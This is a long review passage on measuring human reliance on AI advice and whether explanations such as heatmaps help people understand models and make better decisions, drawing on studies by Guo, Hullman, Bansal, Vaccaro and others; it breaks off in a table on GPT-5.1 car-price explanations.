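Team performance measures how well people did, but not how close a result such as 78 right answers is to the best possible. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, provide a scale for this comparison. They use a hypothetical rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the model's answer, knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information, and always picks the one more likely to be right. This decision-maker's expected score is the *rational benchmark*, $R$. The *rational baseline*, $R_\varnothing$, is the score from always following the person or always following the model, whichever is better.

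Their definition of reliance also differs from the usual one. A person's reliance level is the share of disagreements in which they follow the model, whether or not it was right. Someone who follows it more often than the rational decision-maker would relies too much, and someone who follows it less often relies too little. This definition is meant to remove a contradiction in earlier studies. A team that does worse than the model alone seems to have followed it too rarely, but when researchers look for the errors that hurt the team's performance, they often find people accepting wrong advice, which they call over-reliance.

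To separate the two problems, Guo and colleagues calculate a further score, $R^m$, for a rational decision-maker who has to follow the model exactly as often as the real person did but can choose on which cases. With $B$ as the person's actual score, the losses are

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{R - R_\varnothing} \qquad\qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{R - R_\varnothing}$$

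Reliance loss comes from following the model too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases. In the email example, the user and the model disagree on 34 emails, and the model is right on 22 of them. Always choosing the better of the two answers would get 92 emails right, because both answers are wrong on 8. B follows the model 14 times. If all 14 were among the 22 where the model is right, B would get 84 emails right.

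| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Better of person alone and model alone | 80 | 80 |
| Perfect choice between the two answers | 92 | 92 |
| Disagreements in which the user follows the model | 34 of 34 | 14 of 34 |
| Perfect choice at that rate of following | 80 | 84 |
| Actual right answers | 80 | 78 |
| Lost to the amount of reliance | 12 | 8 |
| Lost to poor discrimination | 0 | 6 |

B therefore relies too little (14 of 34, where 22 would be ideal). B's losses are 0.67 and 0.5 when divided by the 12-email gap between the baseline and the benchmark. They add up to more than 1 because B finishes below the baseline.

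A scores zero for discrimination because A follows the model everywhere and has nothing left to choose, so the zero doesn't show that A can tell good advice from bad. B still rejects the model's answer on 20 emails, where the model is right 11 times and B 9 times. Switching to the model's answer on eight of those at random would bring B to the ideal 22, but the expected gain is less than one email. B could recover all eight emails lost to reliance only by also discriminating perfectly.

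The figure of 92 also depends on a strong assumption, that something visible in each email reveals which answer is right. Suppose instead that the only useful cue is whether the model's confidence is high or low. Its confidence is high on 20 of the disagreements, and it is right on 17 of those. Its confidence is low on the other 14, and it is right on 5. The best policy is then to follow the model only when its confidence is high, which gives 58 + 17 + 9 = 84 right answers. B is now 6 emails short of the benchmark instead of 14, with about 4.2 lost to reliance and 1.8 to discrimination.

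Guo and colleagues face the same difficulty with real data. If every case is unique, calculating from past results amounts to assuming that the rational decision-maker knew all the answers, so they treat the resulting figure as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases and let the decision-maker learn only which answer tends to be right in each group.

They applied the method to three published experiments, using the upper bound and confirming their conclusions with the grouped version. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better than the participants that even choosing perfectly between its answers and their own would barely have beaten it, so the experiment was poorly suited to finding synergy. In the second, the logic task from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the teams achieved synergy but only a small part of the possible gain.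 Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little, and most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. A designer would therefore achieve little by telling people to be more sceptical, but showing them where the model tends to fail might help.

Riedl and Weidmann came to a similar conclusion about the same experiment, including its sentiment tasks. People achieved only 21–38% of the gain that perfect choice would have given. Perfect choice requires hindsight, so people must have achieved a larger share of the gain that was realistically attainable.

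In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, and some made their own prediction before seeing the AI's. The original researchers saw no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Guo and colleagues separated two losses that a total score combines, and found that those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

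The method covers only a choice between two given answers. A person who discusses a problem with a chatbot may reach a third answer and could then beat the "benchmark".

### Three values of an explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) apply similar reasoning to explanations in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They first point out that a program generates an explanation from the model's input and output, so a perfectly rational reader of both could already work out everything in it. Anyone who offers people an explanation therefore assumes that they would otherwise miss something, such as the misspelled sender address that a heatmap would highlight.

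The *theoretic value* is the most that any explanation could add on a given task. It is the difference in performance between the best decisions someone could make using everything in the case and the best they could make knowing only how common each answer is. Suppose half of 100 emails are fraudulent and the text always shows which ones. A perfect reader gets 100 right and someone who gives every email the same label gets 50, so the theoretic value is 50 emails. It depends on the task and not on the explanation, so researchers can calculate it before they design an explanation, and should find another task if it is tiny.

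The *human-complementary value* is the part of this that people don't already have. If B gets 78 of the 100 emails right with the model's labels but no explanation, an explanation could help with at most 22 more. The ceiling is 100 rather than 92 because an explanation might help B see what both B and the model had missed. The *behavioural value* is the effect researchers measure by randomly showing the explanation to some people and not to others. If B's score rose to 81, the explanation would have added 3 correct emails out of a possible 22.

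Guo and colleagues calculated these values for two published experiments. In the hotel-review task, people had gained little from the reviews on their own, so help could improve their accuracy considerably. Heatmaps of important words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points and similar example reviews raised it by 8, but heatmaps that highlighted random words also raised it by 7 (95% confidence interval 3 to 10). Measuring the causal effect shows that displaying an explanation helped, but finding out whether its content helped requires a comparison with a meaningless version. In the task of judging review sentiment, the explanations gave people almost no new information, and none changed accuracy by more than about two points. The researchers say their method would have predicted this before the experiment, although they applied it afterwards.

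Two further demonstrations had no human decision-makers. One used chest X-rays, and a rule-based program working from radiologists' reports supplied the "human" decisions. The payoff was 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for a needless biopsy and 0.5 for no biopsy. The theoretic value was about 0.12, or a quarter of the score without any information about the patient. In the other, a language model judged whether a second model had learned from toxic comments, using descriptions of up to five of that model's internal features. The available information stopped growing after three features, but the judge's accuracy kept rising slowly, reaching a gain of four points with five. This suggests the judge was not using all the information it had, but it doesn't show what people would do.

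The same idea can guide the choice of a model. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports that a model improves people's decisions more when it has more of the information they lack. However, Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that an experiment's design can bias participants and considerably change the size of the measured effect.

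### Could the participants have known better?

Hullman and colleagues raise a more basic objection to much of this research. Before researchers can say that people decided badly, they must show that a perfectly rational participant could have worked out the best decision from the information in the experiment. Participants need to know their options, the possible outcomes, how the researchers will score them, and enough about how the advice relates to the truth.

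Their flight example shows how an ordinary study can fail this test. Participants learn that a model predicts delays with 80% accuracy, but not how common delays are. If the model is equally accurate on late and punctual flights, and half of all flights are late, a warning is right 80% of the time. If only 10 in 100 flights are late, the model correctly flags 8 of them and wrongly flags 18 of the other 90, so a warning is right only 31% of the time. A participant who ignores it may be reasoning correctly. The imagined study also shows participants the model's confidence without explaining exactly what the figure refers to.

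Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Their criteria applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 had given participants enough information in at least one condition, and only 7 did so in every condition. In 25 of the 39, the researchers judged participants' answers by a different rule from the one that set their pay. The sample is several years old, so the figures may not describe current practice.

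This criticism doesn't affect the basic measure of usefulness. If researchers randomly give some people an aid and those people decide better than those without it, the aid caused the improvement, whatever participants knew about the task. But the criticism does mean researchers can't conclude that people were biased or relied on the model too little. For example, if nobody told B that the model gets 80 emails right and B gets only 70, B's caution was not a mistake.

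Participants bring their own knowledge to a study. A frequent flyer, for example, has some idea how often flights are late. Hullman and colleagues argue that the study then also tests whether this idea happens to match the researchers' dataset. They suggest recording people's own predictions first and treating them as part of the available information, as Guo and colleagues do in their work on reliance. The benchmark doesn't require participants to be perfectly rational, which nobody is, because it serves only as a fixed point from which to measure.

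The objection that many real tasks have no agreed payoff is harder to answer. Doctors may weigh a missed disease differently in a young patient and an old one, and a voter may go to the polls simply to feel like a good citizen. In such tasks, an experiment with a clear scoring rule measures how well people pursue the researchers' goals. Hullman and colleagues accept this limit but think a vague goal is worse, because each participant guesses at a different one and their answers are no longer comparable. Researchers can first study what people value, without grading anyone's decisions, and then build the scoring rule from the results.

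Guo and colleagues offer a partial way around the problem. For a yes-or-no decision, the relative harm of the two possible mistakes determines how probable a disease must be before a doctor should act. Researchers can calculate an explanation's value at every such threshold and report the lowest, but this is a severe test because a doctor who would treat even when disease is very unlikely gains nothing from most information. Comparing two explanations across all thresholds is more informative. If one is at least as good at every threshold, researchers can prefer it without agreeing on how to weigh the mistakes. Otherwise, someone still has to decide which mistakes matter more.

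## Do explanations help people understand the model?

Explanations help some people understand a model on some tasks, but people often feel they understand more than they can demonstrate. Most of the evidence concerns heatmaps, which are only one form of explanation. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) reviews 146 papers on presenting explanations and describes several other forms. The table gives five examples for a filter that has labelled an email fraudulent.

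| Form | Example | What a reader can infer | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Red highlighting on "within 24 hours" | Which part of the email counted most | Why it counted |
| Similar cases | Three earlier emails with the same label | What sort of email the filter treats as fraudulent | Which resemblance matters |
| Counterfactual | "Without the attachment, the label would be 'legitimate'" | One change that would reverse the label | What other changes would do |
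| Named concepts | "Time pressure: yes. Request for a reply: no" | Which familiar features the filter detected | What exactly the filter counts as time pressure |
| Written reasons | "The sender claims to be a bank but uses a private address" | A possible reason, in everyday language | Whether this reason really drove the label |

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, distinguish three things a person might understand: the right answer to the task, what the model will answer, and where the model goes wrong. They prove that an explanation computed from the model can, by itself, only help people work out what the model will answer. To find the right answer or spot the model's mistakes, people also need relevant knowledge of their own. For example, highlighting the sender's address in an email shows what influenced the filter, but only someone who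 recognises the address as their landlord's can tell that the filter is wrong. In the paper's experiments, people agreed with the model more often when they couldn't use such knowledge, and also when the explanation fitted what they already believed.

### How can researchers test understanding?

One test is forward simulation, in which people predict the model's outputs, but they can sometimes do this by performing the task themselves. If an email filter is right 90% of the time, someone who sorts every email correctly will also predict 90% of its labels, without knowing anything about the filter. Researchers can prevent this by choosing test cases so that the model is wrong on half of them. They must also ensure that the explanation doesn't give away the answer, as a heatmap would if it were red for fraudulent emails and blue for legitimate ones. One solution is to hide the explanations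 during the test.

Researchers can also ask people to state the model's rule, or to pick the most influential feature from a list. To mark the answers, the researchers have to know the rule themselves, which they rarely do with a real neural network. The results also depend on how well people can put what they have learned into words.

Another test is whether people can tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 online studies with 950 participants. In one, people saw photos of birds with heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a widely used method, and judged whether the model had identified each species correctly. They accepted 72% of its right answers and 67% of its wrong ones. Kim and colleagues left out the species names so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Without such precautions, this test also measures knowledge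 of the subject, because a birdwatcher could spot a misidentified bird without the heatmap.

The quickest method is to ask people how well they think they understand. Many studies use the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) present in *Measures for explainable AI*. Users rate statements about, for example, whether an explanation is complete and whether they understand how the AI works. Hoffman and colleagues say their measures draw on their own statistical evaluations, but Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, consider the scale unvalidated. People may also revise their ratings after seeing their results. In the studies by Kim and colleagues, self-rated understanding then fell from 3.8 to 3.5 (3 meant fair and 4 meant good).

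*Perceived System Predictability* presents a scale for how well people feel they can predict what a system will do. Users rate six statements from 1 to 7. Two concern whether they have seen enough of the system's behaviour, two whether it follows a consistent pattern, and two whether they can predict it overall. One statement is "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." Scores on the three pairs correlated at about 0.9, so researchers can usually average them into a single score.

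The scale's developers tried it on 200 people, who saw 20 verdicts from a simple program and then predicted its verdicts on new sentences. The program judged restaurant reviews by adding up scores for individual words. It handled negation badly, counting "Wasn't good" as positive. Some participants also saw heatmaps or bar charts of how much each word had counted. These displays were faithful to the program, but they didn't measurably improve people's predictions. With only 25 people for each version of the display, the study could have missed a small benefit.

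Heatmaps made the program seem more predictable than bar charts did, although people's predictions were no better. When the researchers added randomness to the program, predictions got worse, but people felt just as able to make them. The correlation between scores on the predictability scale and correct predictions was only 0.05. The study also reports that scale scores predict correctness in an analysis that adjusts for trust and several other factors. In that analysis, people who trusted the program more predicted it less well, while those who found it more predictable did somewhat better. People who trusted the program more also tended to find it more predictable, which may be why the simple correlation is close to zero. A researcher who has only someone's scale score therefore learns almost nothing about how well that person can predict the program.

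### Do better computed scores mean better understanding?

Early studies with images gave reasons to doubt that heatmaps with better computed scores are more helpful to people, which developers assume when they evaluate heatmaps this way. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people looked at heatmaps and judged which of two concepts had mattered more to a model. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

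Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used forward simulation on a larger scale. They recruited 1,150 people, of whom 723 passed the quality checks. Participants studied images and a model's labels, with or without heatmaps, and then predicted its labels for new images without heatmaps. One model told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. After 15 examples, people who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps correctly predicted 84% of its labels, compared with 63% for those who had seen none. Some methods also helped people predict how a model classified leaves. But none of the six methods helped with red foxes and kit foxes, which the model often confused.

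Colin and colleagues think the foxes were difficult because a heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the model, but not which property of that part did. Highlighted snow is easy to interpret, but highlighting on a fox's ear doesn't show whether the ear's shape, size or colour mattered. Heatmaps were least useful where the highlighted parts of the two classes looked alike, which fits this explanation.

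The researchers also measured each method's correctness by removing the pixels it ranked as most important and recording how far the model's score for its label fell. These correctness scores did not predict which methods would help people, and some of the methods with the best scores were among the least useful. The comparison covers only six methods on three tasks, so it is better evidence that correctness scores are an unreliable guide to usefulness than that correctness makes a method less useful.

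In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) had 320 laypeople judge whether a model had labelled images correctly. The correlation between their accuracy and the heatmaps' computed scores was never above 0.22. Kim and colleagues likewise found almost no correlation between such scores and people's confidence in the model's answers. But the scores in both studies measure how well a heatmap covers the object in the picture, rather than whether it shows what drove the output. A correct heatmap for the husky model would highlight the snow and so score badly. The weak correlations are therefore evidence against these scores, but they are little evidence about whether correct explanations help people.

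Nguyen and colleagues also compared heatmaps with similar images from the training data. On a wide range of everyday images, people who saw three similar images judged 76% of the labels correctly, compared with 73% for people who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps and 72% for people who saw only the model's confidence. But on dog breeds, people who saw similar images did worse than those who saw only the confidence (57% against 62%). The similar images often showed a breed that looked almost identical to the right one, which a layperson could easily take as support for the wrong label.

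Different measures can also favour different explanations. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, tested three heatmap methods with 166 people. According to Baer and colleagues, the best method depended on the measure used, whether self-ratings, people's performance or computed scores. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* describes a computed score that predicts which explanations people prefer. However, people can prefer an explanation that does not help them predict what the model will do.

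Image tasks make it hard to isolate the effect of an explanation's correctness. People recognise what is in a picture, so they can often guess the model's label or notice its mistake even when the heatmap is bad. Also, some heatmap methods produce smooth patches and others produce scattered dots, so a less correct heatmap may help more just because it is easier to read.

### An experiment that varied only correctness

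Baer and colleagues avoided both problems by using artificial data. They generated curves that wandered up and down at random, then added a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) at a random place in each. The random ups and downs were about as large as the added peak or valley, so participants could not easily tell which part of the curve mattered. A heatmap marked that part but had the same colours for both classes, so participants had to look at the curve underneath to predict the class.

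The researchers then varied how correct the heatmap was. In one group, it was centred on the added peak or valley. In the other three, they shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the right place. Its general appearance stayed the same.

The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, each saw only one level of correctness. They predicted the labels of 20 curves and learned the AI's answer after each one. They then predicted 20 more without feedback, still with the heatmap on screen. Finally, they described the pattern they thought the AI used and rated the explanations.

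| Explanation correctness | Participants | Mean forward simulation accuracy (guessing = .500) | Participants who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | 2 |

People were clearly less accurate with heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct than with heatmaps that were 100% correct. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, because the 95% confidence interval ran from a drop of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7. Between 70% and 55%, the researchers found no clear drop in accuracy and could rule out one of 10 points or more. They interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which the heatmap is no longer useful to most people and making it even less correct changes little.

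The averages also fit a simpler account than a threshold, in which accuracy declines steadily until it reaches chance. Accuracy fell by similar amounts as heatmap correctness dropped from 100% to 85% (6.6 points) and from 85% to 70% (8.1 points). It stopped falling only near chance, where it had almost no room left to fall. On either account, a heatmap that was 70% correct was nearly useless for this task.

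### Who learned, and what did they learn?

The 51 people shown fully correct heatmaps scored .690 on average, but 23 of them correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 labels, while many of the others were close to guessing. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody predicted more than 15. Lower correctness therefore mainly reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

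The experiment doesn't show why so many people failed even with fully correct heatmaps. Some may not have understood that they had to look at the curve under the colours. When asked for the AI's rule, about one participant in nine across all groups described only the heatmap, saying, for instance, that the AI "focused on the hot areas".

Some people predicted the model's labels well but didn't describe its rule correctly, and others did the opposite. Of the 23 people who predicted well with fully correct heatmaps, 12 named the right rule, 9 named a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. When the heatmaps were 85% correct, 17 people named the right rule, but only 8 of them predicted at least 16 labels correctly. Some of these mismatches may come from the marking, because a brief mention of "peaks" could count as a correct answer. The two people who marked the descriptions initially disagreed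 on 27 of the 200.

Participants' ratings of their own understanding were only weakly related to how accurately they predicted the AI. When the heatmaps were 55% correct, accuracy was close to guessing, yet 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% when the heatmaps were fully correct. Averaged over the four groups, no rating had a correlation with accuracy above 0.24. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, the correlations were between 0.28 and 0.43, but they were close to zero among people who predicted fewer than 16 labels. These subgroups were small and the analysis was unplanned, so it needs repeating before anyone concludes that self-ratings are least informative about the people who most need help.

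### What can't a simulated classifier show?

The experiment used no real AI. The researchers produced the labels attributed to the AI with the same rule that defined the right answer, so the labels were always correct, and anyone who learned the rule also learned how to do the task. A real model can rely on an irrelevant feature, as the husky model relies on snow. A correct explanation of such a model would describe a bad rule, and this experiment can't show whether people would notice the problem.

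It also doesn't show how useful current heatmap methods are. Nobody knows where their correctness falls between 55% and 100%, partly because different ways of computing it give different results. Real heatmaps can also go wrong in other ways, for example by highlighting many irrelevant points instead of one shifted region.

Every participant saw a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether the less correct heatmaps misled people or just didn't help. Colin and colleagues did compare people who studied heatmaps unrelated to the model with people who had no heatmaps. Those who studied the unrelated heatmaps did slightly worse on two tasks and slightly better on the third, so the question remains open.

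### Does prediction amount to understanding?

Colin and colleagues treat prediction as the test of understanding, because people who have grasped a model's rule should be able to apply it to new cases. Baer and colleagues see it as only one of several abilities that make up understanding. The nine people who predicted well but named the wrong rule could fit either view. They may have learned to recognise the right shape without being able to describe it, much as people recognise a face. Or they may have learned to use the heatmap without forming an accurate idea of how the AI decides.

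The two experiments also differed in whether participants could see the heatmaps during the test. Colin and colleagues hid them, so participants had to rely on what they had already learned about the model. Baer and colleagues left them visible, so a high score shows only that someone could predict the AI with an explanation in front of them.

How much understanding the model matters depends on the user. A clerk whose software always displays a heatmap may only need to know how to read it. A loan applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs to know what it was based on, not just be able to predict the lender's next decision.

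## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

Explanations have rarely helped people make better decisions than they make with only the model's answer and a confidence figure. The main exceptions are tasks where the explanation lets people check the answer quickly.

Early experiments found that people decided better with an AI's advice and explanations than on their own, but this doesn't show that they noticed when an explanation made no sense and rejected the advice, as researchers had hoped. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the AI alone would have done better still in these experiments. In one of them, people correctly judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When an AI is much more accurate than people, anything that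 makes them follow it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they learn nothing from the explanation.

### What happens when the AI is no better than the person?

Bansal and colleagues (2021) therefore chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from the admission test for American law schools. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Guo and colleagues later re-analysed this experiment.

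Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words. For the logic questions, it was a one- or two-sentence argument that a researcher had adapted from a textbook. The study recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 completed each version. Participants found out after every item whether they had been right. Those judging reviews earned an extra bonus only if they scored above 90%, which they could not do just by copying the AI.

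People judging beer reviews were right 82% of the time alone and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence. The AI alone was right 84% of the time. When the AI also highlighted words to explain its answer, people were right 88% of the time. Explanations made no significant difference on this task or the other two. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects largely cancelled out. Highlights chosen by a person were not significantly better than the AI's, which suggests that poor explanations were not the main problem.

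The researchers also tried explaining both possible answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final accuracy didn't improve. One reason may be that the AI was right on 18 of the 25 reviews where it was least confident, so people who doubted it indiscriminately would have rejected more correct answers than wrong ones.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged one, people who saw an explanation of its answer did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could spot these mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less after seeing it make obvious errors.

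### What do many experiments show together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary. On average, people with AI did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Results did not differ significantly between experiments that showed explanations and those that didn't, or between experiments that showed confidence figures and those that didn't.

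Synergy did depend on who was better at the task. It was positive when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46) and negative when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people did two tasks with help from an AI that was right 73% of the time. They identified 81% of birds correctly alone and 90% with the AI. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

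Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work. The average only partly supports this, because it puts heatmaps and written arguments in one category and compares experiments that also differ in many other ways. They suspect that the effect of explanations depends on factors such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to test this. However, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites an earlier meta-analysis that made a more direct comparison and also found that, on average, advice with explanations improved performance no more than advice alone.

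### Would explanations help if people learned from their mistakes?

Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the experimental designs in the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. Participants typically attended one session and judged about 30 cases without any practice. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback, which means telling participants the right answer after a decision.

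Feedback could make explanations more useful. Suppose an email filter often highlights "within 24 hours" as a reason to suspect fraud. A reader who is told whether each email was fraudulent may discover that the highlight is a reliable sign of fraud in emails from strangers but not from colleagues. Without feedback, the highlight looks equally convincing in both cases.

The results fit this idea. In studies with explanations but no feedback, synergy was clearly negative (*g* = −0.31, 95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, it tended to be positive (*g* = 0.30), but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true value could be zero or slightly negative. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations.

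None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so the pattern is only a correlation. Studies with feedback may also have had easier tasks, more motivated participants or a better-matched AI. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis, adjusting for each factor in the original meta-analysis one at a time, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. But these adjustments can't rule out differences that nobody recorded.

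The evidence is also narrower than it looks, because only 24 of the 370 results involved both explanations and feedback, and these came from at most four studies. In one of them, Bansal and colleagues deliberately made synergy easier to achieve by matching the AI's accuracy to people's. Their participants achieved synergy on all three tasks when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and adding explanations did not significantly improve their performance. In the re-analysis, these results count as positive synergy with explanations and feedback, even though the explanations don't seem to have caused it.

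Berger and colleagues may have underestimated the benefit of feedback, because most studies report an average over all cases, including the early ones, before participants have had time to learn. In three datasets that recorded individual decisions in order, people learned to agree more with an AI that outperformed them, but only when they had informative signals to learn from.

An experiment could settle the question by randomly assigning people to receive explanations, feedback, both or neither. All four groups would see the same cases and the same advice. After a learning phase, everyone would judge new cases without feedback. If Berger and colleagues are right, explanations should help more in the groups that had feedback earlier, and those groups should also have become better at telling right advice from wrong.

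Even a clear success with explanations would not help every decision-maker. A loan officer, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

### Does the explanation make the answer easier to check?

One account of the mixed results is that explanations help only when they make an answer much easier to check than to work out. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) illustrates this with a maze. If an AI says only that the maze can be solved, a person must either believe it or solve the maze themselves. If the AI also draws the route, the person can quickly check whether it crosses a wall. Even an AI that is worse than people at mazes can save them work this way, because they only need to solve the mazes where its route fails. However, a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze can't be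 solved.

Highlighted words in a review show what influenced the AI, but they don't offer a similar check, because a reader still has to read the rest to find out whether the reviewer changed their mind at the end. The arguments for the logic questions had a related problem, since judging whether an argument is sound takes about as much thought as answering the question.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this account in five maze experiments with 731 people and a simulated AI. They changed one cost or benefit at a time:

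- **Harder mazes.** On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. On harder mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance.
- **Clearer explanations.** The easier an explanation was to follow, the more it reduced over-reliance.
- **Higher pay.** People accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them more.
- **The value of an explanation.** When the researchers measured how much money an explanation was worth to people, it was worth more on hard mazes and when it was easy to understand.

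These experiments are the best evidence for the account because the researchers varied how much effort checking took, and over-reliance changed as predicted. But mazes are an unusually favourable test, since anyone can see whether a line crosses a wall.

Fok and Weld looked for the same pattern in 29 published comparisons. They judged that the explanation let people check the answer in five of them, including the mazes and questions that people could answer from a passage of text. All five showed synergy. Of the other 24, 21 showed no synergy, and three showed synergy that people also achieved without explanations. The pattern is strong, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were public. A fairer test would first measure how long people take to check an answer with the explanation and how long they take to solve the task without it, then use those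 times to predict where the explanation will help.

If the account is right, an explanation can be useful without describing how the model works. A filter might support its warning with a link to the bank's page, which says the bank never asks for passwords by email. The reader can check this and reject the email, even if the filter flagged it because of its subject line's wording. Fok and Weld conclude that explanation correctness is largely irrelevant to decisions about single cases, although they accept that developers may need correct explanations to find faults.

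### Do people skip explanations because thinking takes effort?

A second account is that people could often use an explanation but don't make the effort. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, the threshold for accepting advice is *a* − λ/(1 + β), where *a* is the person's accuracy alone, λ is the effort of working alone and β is the penalty for a mistake. The threshold falls as that effort rises. If someone is right 80% of the time alone, the effort counts as half a point and a mistake loses one point, the threshold is advice that is right 55% of the time. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Thinking Pays Off* that over-reliance can therefore be a rational way to save effort.

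They propose paying a bonus θ for each right answer that people work out themselves, which changes the threshold to

$$a + \frac{\theta a - \lambda}{1+\beta}$$

With θ = λ/*a*, the second term disappears, so the person should accept advice only when the AI is at least as likely as they are to be right. In the example, the bonus would be 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63 points.

Holstein and colleagues tested two bonus schemes with 180 people, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted photos. They saw the AI's label and confidence for each photo, but no explanation, and either accepted the label or chose their own. One group earned only a fixed amount per right answer. A second group could also earn a bonus on every photo, and a third only on photos where the AI was unsure.

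| Pay | AI's label accepted | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Bonus on every photo | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Bonus only where the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% |

Both bonuses made people accept the AI's label far less often. Part of this drop was only apparent, because some people chose to answer themselves and then entered the AI's label to collect the bonus. The general bonus encouraged this most. The targeted bonus seems to have raised accuracy from 50% to 57% on photos where people usually do better than the AI.

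The researchers report that the targeted bonus significantly improved overall accuracy, but their statistics don't support this. The standardised difference was only 0.09. With 60 people in each group, that would normally give a test statistic of about 0.5, which could easily occur by chance, yet the paper reports 5.04. Their weighting probably treated the sample as much larger than it was. The experiment shows that pay affects how often people accept advice, but it doesn't establish that their decisions improved.

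Another approach is to make it harder for people to accept the AI's advice quickly. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested "cognitive forcing" measures, such as making people wait before they see the AI's explanation. These measures reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing explanations. They helped people who enjoy demanding thinking the most, and people tended to like and trust the system less when it made them think. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that forcing also reduced reliance on correct advice.

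In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) had 108 people answer questions about meal planning for diabetes. People were not significantly more accurate when the AI asked them questions that prompted reflection or when they could give it feedback. With only 18 people per group, the study could easily have missed a benefit. Its results for text and visual explanations are also contradictory, so it is weak evidence about either.

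People think more when they have a reason to, but the extra thought helps only if it lets them work out whether the advice is right. For example, someone who spends another minute studying the highlighted words in a review may still be unable to tell.

### Do explanations simply make advice more persuasive?

If explanations mainly persuade, people who see them should follow both right and wrong advice more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this with written explanations from the language model GPT-5.1. Each of the 240 participants judged whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high, with no feedback on whether their judgements were correct. GPT-5.1 gave an overall verdict on each car based on its photos and specifications. Some participants also saw separate verdicts, one from the photos alone and one from the specifications alone. Half the participants saw written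 explanations as well.

| What people saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 56% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 63.1% |
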